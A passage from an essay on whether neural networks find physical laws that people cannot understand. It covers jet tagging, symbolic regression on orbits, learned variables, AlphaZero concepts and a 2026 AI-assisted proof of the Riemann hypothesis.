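Here z is a cell's share of the jet's momentum, and θ is the angle between two cells. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the most energetic particles, and the square root makes the sum sensitive to small angles. Physicists had not used this observable before, but they can tell what it measures from the formula.

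Physicists had a reason to overlook it. They prefer observables that stay the same when a particle splits into two that travel in exactly the same direction, because they can calculate such observables from the theory of the strong force. A sum of squared momentum shares changes when this happens. A particle with a fifth of the momentum contributes 0.04 to the sum, but two particles with a tenth each contribute a total of only 0.02. When Faucett and colleagues allowed only observables that such splits leave unchanged, the best one raised the score to just 95.07 per cent. The network's advantage came from a quantity that people can define and measure but find hard to predict from theory.

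The network also helped guide the search for observables. In another search, which began with only the jet's mass and momentum, Faucett and colleagues used the correct labels instead of the network's decisions, and the resulting observables performed worse. Even the best possible tagger puts some pairs in the wrong order, and a search guided by labels keeps returning to those pairs even though no observable can fix them.

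This result refutes "always", but it doesn't fully translate the image network into observables. The two taggers performed equally well, yet the seven observables and the image network still disagreed on about 3 per cent of pairs, as the original six had. A network was also still combining the seven observables into a score. The performance gap was small to begin with, and a stronger network might have reopened it.

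### Fifteen observables against raw data

The gap is larger for top quarks. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compared six taggers on detailed simulations of ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors. The baseline used 15 observables, while the other five used data on up to 80 particles in each jet. All six were set to keep half of the top jets.

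| Tagger | Input | Parameters | Background jets let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | Image of the jet | 1,499,585 | 1 in 18 |
| Energy flow network | Particles, weighted by momentum | 959,251 | 1 in 24 |
| Baseline | 15 observables | 133,381 | 1 in 47 |
| Dense network | Particles | 876,641 | 1 in 73 |
| Particle flow network | Particles | 754,501 | 1 in 93 |
| ParticleNet | Particles and their neighbours | 764,887 | 1 in 156 |

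Out of a million background jets, about 21,000 would get past the 15 observables and 6,400 would get past ParticleNet. This supports Schwartz's view, although nobody used ParticleNet to search for a sixteenth observable, an approach Faucett and colleagues might have taken.

Two of the five networks did worse than the observables, even though they used raw data. One of these, the energy flow network, is structured much like the particle flow network, which let through only about a quarter as many background jets. The main difference is that the energy flow network gives little weight to low-energy particles, which makes its output easier to calculate from theory. As with the W jets, much of the useful information seems to be where theorists find calculation hardest.

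The baseline is also only partly transparent. A physicist can say what each of its 15 observables means, but the network that combines them has 133,381 parameters.

### How much is left to detect

No tagger can be perfect, because some ordinary jets look exactly like top jets. Statisticians have known the best possible strategy since 1933. For a jet with measurements x, it uses the likelihood ratio

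p(x | top) / p(x | ordinary)

which says how many times more often top quarks produce such a jet than ordinary quarks and gluons do. The best tagger keeps the jets whose ratio is above some cutoff. No other tagger that keeps the same share of top jets can let through less background. The gap Schwartz describes therefore has a ceiling, at least while the kind of data stays the same.

Nobody can calculate this ratio directly for realistic jets. Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, got around the problem by training a network to generate artificial jets. The network produces each jet one particle at a time, as a language model produces words, and gives the jet's exact probability, so the best possible performance on these jets is known. A perfect tagger that kept half of the top jets would let through one background jet in 3,300, but the best existing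 taggers let through one in 550. Training a tagger on ten times as many jets barely helped. If real jets are similar, even the strongest networks miss most of what there is to detect.

Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, suspected that the generator caused the gap between the best tagger and the optimum. They found an even larger gap with an improved version of that generator. But with a different kind of generator, which doesn't sort particles into a fixed vocabulary, the best tagger came within a factor of two of the optimum.

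To decide between the two generators, Pang and colleagues trained the language-model generator on jets made by the other, for which they knew the true optimum. It made top and ordinary jets look far easier to separate than they were. The exaggeration got worse with fewer training jets, so they think the generator had partly memorised them. Their own generator is imperfect too, since a classifier could partly tell its jets from the simulated ones it was meant to copy. They can't rule out subtle features that both their generator and the taggers miss.

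*The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (Koller and Reyes-González, 2026) applied the first method to other particles. The gap nearly closed for some W, Z and Higgs jets but stayed large for top jets. Koller and Reyes-González suggest that top jets have a richer structure, which leaves more for better taggers to find. The pattern also fits the rival explanation, modelling error. Pang and colleagues showed that a small error in modelling two groups greatly inflates the apparent optimum when the groups are already easy to separate, and top jets are the easiest of these jets to separate. Koller and Reyes-González now decline to give a definite value for the limit.

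An estimate on paper gives a rough check. Larkoski (2026), in *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, asked how often an ordinary jet that contains a bottom quark would pass for a top jet. The bottom quark must give off an energetic gluon, the gluon must split in turn, and the masses must come out close to those of the top quark and the W boson. Each splitting is unlikely, and the probability of the whole sequence is about

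0.006 × (dm_t / m_t) × (dm_W / m_W)

where m_t and m_W are the two masses and dm_t and dm_W are the errors that the tagger tolerates. If each error is a third of the mass, one ordinary jet in 1,500 passes. Larkoski puts the likely range at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, roughly the scale modern taggers reach. This is too rough to settle the dispute, and Larkoski doesn't take sides. But it shows that people can explain most of the networks' success with a short calculation from known physics. What they can't easily do is reduce the rest to a compact observable, and Larkoski accepts that the possible differences between jets eventually become too many for that.

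If Pang and colleagues are right, the best top taggers can improve by only about another factor of two on the data they tested, which were the momenta of the 40 most energetic particles in each jet. That limits how far the gap between neural networks and physicists' measures can grow, though new kinds of measurement would raise the limit.

The recent history of bottom tagging shows how much such changes can matter. GN2, a network that ATLAS now uses, works directly on the tracks. Its successor, GN3, accepts a wider selection of tracks and also takes in neutral particles, which leave no tracks. According to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026), GN3 cuts the background from light quarks and gluons by a further factor of about 2.3 in simulated collisions. The best networks have therefore kept increasing their lead over the older taggers, as Schwartz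 predicted. But some of this progress may come from better inputs, and Larkoski notes that the great majority of the field has turned to training networks. The gap between networks and the best observables people *could* design may therefore have grown much less.

### What the extra accuracy consists of

These comparisons can't reveal whether an unknown law of nature explains the remaining gap, because people wrote the simulators that produced the jets, and everything a network detects in a simulated jet follows from that code. The programs begin with quantum field theory at about a thousandth of the width of a proton, simulate a series of random splittings of quarks and gluons, turn these into ordinary particles, and track those particles through the detector. Gambhir and colleagues describe such programs as combining first principles with approximate models and parameters fitted to data.

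The networks are therefore better than people at finding the consequences of rules people already know. As with the cellular automaton Rule 110, this is a limit on what people can compute, and it does not support the claim that they cannot understand the laws themselves.

Some of the advantage could also come from quirks of the simulators, as Schwartz warned in 2021. Physicists had little reason to make sure that the simulators got every subtle correlation between particles right until networks began to exploit those correlations. A network might do well by picking up a pattern that exists in the simulator but not in nature.

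Physicists have tested this most thoroughly for bottom jets. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, compared GN2 with its predecessor, which combines the outputs of smaller, specialised algorithms. Jets in real collisions aren't labelled, but physicists can find bottom jets by selecting collisions that produce an electron, a muon of opposite charge and two jets. About 90 per cent of these collisions come from pairs of top quarks, each of which leaves a bottom quark behind. With both taggers set to keep 70 per cent of bottom jets, GN2 cut the background from light quarks and gluons by a factor of 1.8 in real collisions, and that from charm quarks by a factor of 3.5. The charm figure is partly due to the physicists' choice to tune GN2 to favour rejecting charm.

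Replacing the simulator changed GN2's efficiency for bottom jets by less than 2 per cent and for charm jets by up to 10 per cent. The changes were similar for the older tagger, so most of GN2's advantage is real. The evidence is weaker for top jets, because when ATLAS varied the simulated jets within the known errors of the detector and the theory, the most accurate taggers had the largest uncertainties. Some of ParticleNet's lead might therefore disappear in real data.

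The remaining explanation is that a network combines many small, known effects better than people do. Larkoski gives an example from top jets, where the two quarks from the W boson radiate mostly into the region between them. This helps a little to distinguish a top jet from an ordinary one. Many such hints could add up to a substantial advantage without any one being hard to understand.

The design of GN2 supports this explanation for bottom jets. During training, its designers also made it predict which process produced each track and which tracks began at the same point. When they removed both tasks, its rejection of background fell by up to 30 per cent. The points it identified also gave nearly the right masses for the decaying particles, although nobody had trained it to do so. So at least part of what GN2 computes is what physicists had been trying to reconstruct by hand.

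Finding something outside the known laws would require training on real collisions. Schwartz describes a way to do this without labels. Quarks start about 80 per cent of the jets in collisions that produce a Z boson and one jet, but only about 40 per cent in collisions that produce two jets. Gluons start the rest. A network that learns to tell the two samples apart must pick up differences between quark jets and gluon jets as they occur in nature. If it relied on a difference that no simulator reproduces, physicists would suspect the approximate models of how quarks turn into ordinary particles before they suspected an unknown law.

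## What neural networks trained on moving bodies have learned

Physicists already know the laws that govern how planets and pendulums move, so they can check whether a network trained on these motions has learned them. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned Newton's law of gravity or an unfamiliar rule that works just as well. It might also have learned no general rule, only shortcuts that work on orbits like those in its training data. Accurate prediction alone therefore can't support premise 3, which requires a network with a general rule that people can neither extract nor learn.

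### Searching for a formula

The main tool for getting a formula out of data, or out of a network, is symbolic regression. Suppose a physicist measures the force between two bodies at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and gets 12.0, 3.1, 1.3 and 0.7. The physicist gives a program some ingredients: the distance r, adjustable constants and the four operations of arithmetic. The program makes random short formulas, adjusts the constants in each to fit the measurements, and keeps the formulas that do best for their length. It then changes a symbol in one of these, or swaps pieces between two of them, and tests the results. After many rounds it might report these:

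| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.28 | 1 | 20.7 |
| 9.95/r | 3 | 3.7 |
| 12.02/r² | 5 | 0.0033 |
| 12.02/r² − 0.003 | 7 | 0.0033 |

The third formula has five symbols because the program writes r² as r × r. Each formula has two more symbols than the one above it. The step to 9.95/r makes the error about six times smaller, the step to 12.02/r² makes it another 1,100 times smaller, and the last step makes almost no difference. A program that scores each formula by the proportional drop in error per added symbol will therefore choose 12.02/r². Like the two-part score, this method weighs a formula's length against its errors, but more crudely.

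Long formulas are hard to find this way. With ten symbols to choose from, there are ten billion strings of length ten, and making the string one symbol longer multiplies that number by ten.

A well-known early success was AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020. It recovered the 100 textbook equations Schwartz discussed. But people had already found these equations, and lecturers had picked them for students to learn. The program also received the right variables in advance, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that it could find a law no person would have thought of.

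An earlier paper, *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019), presents a program that looks for several small theories instead of one big one. Each theory has a rule for making predictions and a test of where the rule applies. If training produces a number such as 1.4999917, the program checks whether 3/2 would work as well. In simulated worlds that combined gravity, electromagnetism, springs and bouncing, the program's mean squared errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary network of similar complexity.

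### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used data from the solar system instead of simulated worlds. The data came from NASA and covered the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

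For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network calculates a force from the separation of the two bodies and from two adjustable numbers, one for each body. The program adds up the forces on each body, divides the total by that body's number, and compares the result with the body's acceleration in the data, so the adjustable numbers act as masses. Training had to find both the force law and the mass of every body except the Sun, whose mass the researchers set to 1.

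The trained network's predicted orbits matched the data at first and began to drift after several months. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the part that calculates forces. The program tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

This is Newton's law. The bold **r** is an arrow of length r from one body to the other, so dividing it by r³ leaves a force that weakens as 1/r². The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration and can only be inferred from its pull on others.

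People had built a good part of the answer into the network. They designed it so that forces act between pairs of bodies, the forces are equal and opposite, and acceleration is force divided by mass. Training only had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance between them. Miles Cranmer and colleagues had introduced this kind of design in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) so that parts of the network would correspond to quantities in mechanics. Lemos and colleagues therefore knew where in the network to look for a force.

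### A good predictor with no law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave their network much less help. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network learned to predict a planet's next bins as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

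To test whether the network had learned anything about forces, the researchers trained it further on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and had it predict the force in 1,000 others. The force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit, so they also gave the network two correct forces from each of the 1,000 systems. Within a system, only the distance changes the force, so a network that had learned Newton's law could have worked out the rest. They then ran symbolic regression on five random samples of the predictions.

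Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three of the five did not contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple program that used the true masses, positions and velocities to look up the most similar known cases. The same search, run on this program's predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

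The network probably contains no simple force law, rather than five different ones. When no short formula fits a set of predictions well, symbolic regression still returns the one that fits least badly, and another sample of predictions will often give a different formula.

In another test, which didn't rely on formulas, the researchers made 100 small data sets in which the correct answer depended only on a system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained the network on each set and compared its predictions for new cases. A network that used the state would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This one often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and it also often made similar predictions for orbits whose states were very different.

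A network can predict the next item in a sequence without tracking the whole state. Vafa and colleagues also studied networks that nearly always produced legal moves after being trained on records of the board game Othello. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

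### Two past positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to choices in its design. One of these was the use of bins. At the start of training, nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and training never fully corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the bins' positions from the network's internal values, they could account for only 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With such an inaccurate map, a network can't reliably calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

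They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. They also added small random errors to the inputs during training, so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. These networks predicted orbits better than versions with bins, but whether they calculated forces accurately depended on how many past positions they could use. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws give approximately

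next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are therefore enough for a network that can calculate the acceleration, and a network given only two positions has little other information to use. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. This requires only Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, which is older than Newton's law.

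Liu and colleagues checked this by measuring how well weighted sums of a network's internal values could reproduce the forces and the dimensions of the ellipse. A score of 1 means the sums reproduce a quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Forces | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a hundred positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. But it had learned the less general law, since an ellipse describes only one planet orbiting one star. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would predict motion better in unfamiliar situations.

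### Variables that people did not choose

All these researchers described the motion using positions. Chen and colleagues instead let training determine the variables. They filmed nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, and trained a network to predict the next frames of each video. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, which the network had to compress into a much shorter list before predicting.

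To work out how many variables a system needs, Chen and colleagues treated each list of numbers as a point and counted its neighbours within a given distance. Doubling that distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d if there are d variables. For a rigid double pendulum, they correctly found four variables, since its state consists of two angles and two speeds of rotation. A second network then compressed each list to four numbers.

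With some labelled examples, the researchers could roughly convert the pendulums' variables into familiar ones, with a typical error of about 6 degrees for the angle of a single pendulum and about 10 degrees for the angles of a double one. They left translating the variables of more complex systems into ordinary physics to future work, so nobody knows whether the flame's variables correspond to anything physicists have a name for.

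Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert that the program produced the same number of variables each time they restarted it, but the variables were different. He concluded that there are other ways to describe the universe. In an article from Columbia Engineering, Qiang Du, who co-led the work, asked, "What other laws are we missing simply because we don't have the variables?"

But different variables can describe the same physics. If θ is a pendulum's angle and ω is its speed of rotation, in suitable units, then u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω describe the pendulum just as completely, since θ = (u + v)/2 and ω = (u − v)/2. A network in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) similarly learned two variables for gravity, each a mixture of distance and velocity.

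Some of the strangeness also comes from how researchers train the networks. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that the variables are highly disorganised unless training favours smooth ones, which are much easier to analyse. The method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) produced variables that change continuously, whereas those from Chen and colleagues' method jump about. It also estimated the number of variables more accurately. For an elastic pendulum, which needs six, it gave 6.00, while the older method gave 4.46. People may not recognise a machine's variables because nobody trained it to produce recognisable ones.

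### Whether separate networks reach the same theory

Physicists have two standard ways to describe motion without working directly with forces. Both use a system's kinetic energy T, the energy of its motion, and its potential energy V, which depends on position. One combines them into a function called the Hamiltonian, usually T + V, and the other into a function called the Lagrangian, usually T − V. Each function has its own rule for predicting motion, and the predictions are the same where both apply.

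Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, designed a network that could learn either description or something else. It learns one function for each physical system and predicts the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 expressions, most of which involve that function's rates of change. The researchers trained 1,000 copies with different random starting values, first on a spring and then also on a pendulum, gravity, a spring that obeys relativity and two invented systems.

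When the networks had seen only the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent had learned something close to a Hamiltonian. After the researchers added gravity, the networks shifted towards a Lagrangian. They also relied on fewer expressions. One network trained on the spring alone used about 42 of the 172, although one would have been enough. As another network learned three more systems, the number of expressions important for the spring fell from 20 to 6.

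Fu and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that the networks agree. They don't find the shift very surprising, because the coordinates they used suit the Lagrangian and prevent the Hamiltonian from fitting well. Part of the agreement is just that the networks got the right answer, since the main pattern they shared for the simpler systems was the true acceleration. All the networks also had the same design and used the same list of expressions, which included both textbook theories.

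This is weak evidence that machines working independently would arrive at human physics. It also does not support the idea that they would find an unfamiliar theory that works equally well, since Fu and colleagues looked for a third description among the 172 expressions and did not find one.

### Whether a short formula is enough

People may still not understand a network after symbolic regression has turned it into a formula. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) compared 16 papers on finding equations from data. All 16 treated short formulas as interpretable, and only two also considered what physical mechanism a formula describes.

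Rowan and Doostan imagine an engineer who pushes on the end of a beam with a force F and finds that it moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are measured constants. The engineer can recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it bends further. Now suppose that F is the number of hours a student spends studying and u is the student's test result. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what either term represents.

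They therefore call a learned model interpretable only if people can derive it from basic physical principles or it supplies a measured part of a model that people can derive. By this definition, a complicated formula for the energy stored in a stretched material is interpretable, because engineers know what role it plays. Kepler's laws, though short, were not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later.

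Vafa and colleagues' results support the complaint that a short formula isn't necessarily interpretable. The formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is nonsense, even though it has fewer symbols than Newton's law. But Rowan and Doostan's definition has the odd consequence, which they accept, that a new basic law can never be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from.

Rowan and Doostan's definition is closer to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, which is low at first for any really new law. Kepler's laws were highly interpretable in Gambhir and colleagues' sense as soon as Kepler published them, since an astronomer could see how they worked and what followed from them. Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short formulas, because someone may later derive one from basic principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but there is little hope of deriving a deep network.

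### Telling a law from a patchwork

Lemos and colleagues' network contained a general law, Newton's, but nobody could have found it by reading the network's parameters. The parameters of Vafa and colleagues' transformer are just as unreadable, and it apparently contained no general law. Being unable to read a network therefore tells people very little about whether it has found something deep.

If the new data resemble the old, accuracy on them doesn't show that a network has learned a general law either, since the transformer passed that test easily. A better test is to change the conditions, for example by giving the network a star heavier than any in its training data, or two stars instead of one. A patchwork of rules will probably fail after such a change, but a general law should keep working. Lemos and colleagues expect their network to be accurate only on data like its training data,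 whereas the formula they extracted from it also applies to galaxies.

Researchers who can't change the conditions can retrain the network on a few examples of a related quantity, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces. They can also repeat the search for a formula with different samples and random starting values. A real law should come out the same each time, apart from changes of variables. These tests need a control like the look-up program, because researchers learn nothing from the failure of a search that could never have found the law.

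Testing a network's internal values for a known quantity, as Liu and colleagues did, is less informative. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. As Liu and colleagues point out, researchers also have to know what they are looking for, so the test would miss an unfamiliar law.

Changing the conditions doesn't have this drawback, because people can check predictions without knowing the law behind them. If a network kept predicting correctly in new conditions where every known theory failed, and repeated searches found no formula that people could follow, physicists would have good evidence for the kind of law that premise 3 describes. None of these experiments has produced such a case. Simulated orbits and simulated jets never could, because they follow only laws that people already know.

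## Whether people can learn what a machine has found

In symbolic regression, people take a network apart to learn what it has found. A machine that really understood a law might be able to teach it to them instead, and then it would matter much less that nobody could read the network. Mario Krenn and Matthew Schwartz disagree about whether such a machine could always teach people what it understood.

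### A teacher, a student and a referee

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of whether a machine has understood a theory or has only calculated with it. A teacher, which may be a machine, explains the theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a variety of situations, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Krenn and colleagues argue that scientists already judge one another in much this way.

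Krenn and colleagues propose that passing on an idea to an expert is enough to show that a machine understands it. They add that, conversely, a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it. They believe this "should always be possible", even for ideas far beyond what experts know today.

The converse doesn't follow from the first claim, since many good physicists are bad teachers. It is also the part that conflicts with premise 3, because it implies that no machine could understand a law that a human expert couldn't learn. Krenn and colleagues offer little support for it beyond the hope that better displays of data and conversations with language models will help.

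Schwartz replied that nobody expects a cat to learn calculus, and he cited Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion if it could talk. He thinks people can only reduce what a machine understands to their own language, because they can't process the machine's language directly.

That is plausible for a jet tagger, which gives people only a score for each jet. It is less plausible for a language model, because people train it on their own writing. Schwartz's comment describes one such model, Google's Minerva, which answered school and college science questions with explanations in words and equations. A cat and its owner share no such language. But a shared language may not be enough if the idea is too hard.

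Neither view is easy to test. If a student fails to learn an idea, the teaching may have been poor or the student may have needed more time. A success shows only that the student could learn that particular idea. A long run of successes would make Schwartz's view less likely but couldn't refute it.

### Experiments that nobody had thought of

Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and heard of no machine that had gained new understanding by itself, but some scientists had learned something general from a program's output. One group was calculating how ammonia behaves under high pressure. They expected a dense phase of NH₃, but found that the stable arrangement was alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, which is common in acid-base chemistry, and scientists can now apply the idea to matter under pressure without running a simulation.

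In quantum optics, a program searching for new experiments found one with far more entanglement than its users expected. They worked out why, and the principle they found made a later program's results easier to understand, because it allowed the program to draw its designs as graphs that people can quickly interpret.

Gravitational-wave detectors were harder to understand. A gravitational wave slightly stretches and squeezes space as it passes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects this by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that comes back. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to look for better designs, described in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which a physics journal published in 2025.

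The program starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. Each part has adjustable numbers, such as how much light a mirror reflects and how far it is from the next one. A simulator calculates how much noise would hide a gravitational wave. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the noise, and repeats this until no small change helps. It does this from many starting points and simplifies the best designs.

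In simulations, the best of these would let a detector find sources in a volume of space up to 50 times larger. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so such a detector would reach up to about 3.7 times as far.

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the first designs were incomprehensible and had no sense of symmetry. This fits Schwartz's suggestion that machines may not need the symmetries that people rely on. The team tidied up the designs but still took months to understand one of them. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried.

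Adhikari estimated that this idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive, enough to search a third to a half more space. People could learn this design, and the principle behind it was already in the literature. The team had not explained all 50 of its designs, so it put them in a public collection for others to study.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and to teach them those ideas.

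AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that separate the lines of play AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the stronger version's moves. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that people didn't already know it.

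Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

That conclusion holds for the concepts the players were taught. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the first filter had removed concepts that were hard to teach even to another network. The sample was also small, with four players who each solved a few dozen positions, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. A comparison group that practised on ordinary positions would show how much.

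The grandmasters also passed an easier test than the one Krenn and colleagues propose. They had to find AlphaZero's moves, whereas in the proposed test a referee would ask them to explain the idea behind the moves. AlphaZero didn't explain anything; the researchers extracted the concepts and chose the examples.

### Shorter proofs within days

The closest record of machines going beyond what people had achieved comes from mathematics in 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

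In early November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of its two namesakes, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

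Another example concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ralph Furman used Anthropic's model Claude to show that slightly more than two-thirds of them do. The previous record was slightly more than five-twelfths.

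By September another mathematician, Lamzouri, had a new proof, which is listed in the references of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). In November, Ye derived the result from the ideas in two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude (*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, 2026). If so, people could have found a proof as early as about 2000.

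### How far people understand the Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, again found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

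The proof is correct. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checking programs accepted them.

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Alpöge announced it before mastering all the mathematics in it, and he did not release a written version. The written version is 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

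The outline was clear quite soon. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate concerns a sum G(x) over the prime numbers up to x, which compares them with what one would expect on average. For any small number ε, a suitable combination of such sums satisfies

G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

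throughout certain ranges of x, and these ranges occur however far along the number line one goes. In the second step, mathematicians show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would leave a trace in the sum that this bound forbids, so there are no zeros there. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

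The estimate is the difficult part. Its proof uses advanced tools from number theory, including chains of about √x "theta lifts". Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein also put together a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from a version of the hard estimate, which it reduces to thirteen further statements but does not prove any of them outright.

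On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on this work, though Holtz acknowledges that one arithmetic bound is still missing. So within two weeks mathematicians could explain how the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but not fully why the estimate is true.

People may not have to wait for entirely new concepts. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. People invented those ideas, many of which concern symmetry, so they are not the superhuman concepts that Schwartz imagined. The proof's difficulty seems to come from its length and the number of fields it combines. But Claude was trained on human mathematics, so its reliance on human concepts isn't surprising.

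Aaronson expects that it will take years to distil the ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a lecture last summer that his colleagues should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable part of digesting a proof comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share the ideas in them. They point out that anyone with the right training can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else. They describe well what mathematicians want from a proof, but they give no reason to doubt the theorem.

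A readable explanation can also differ from what the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, and the three found that the two proofs don't correspond. A student who learned the written proof would have learned a different argument from the one the computer verified. In Krenn's test, the referee might not notice, since the teacher and the student would give the same explanation.

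### What physicists said in 2026

In *AI's black box problem*, published in Physics World in July, Malone (2026) asked what happens if AI produces answers that people can't, or don't, understand. These cases are easy to confuse. In late November nobody understood the whole Riemann proof, but that was very little evidence that nobody could.

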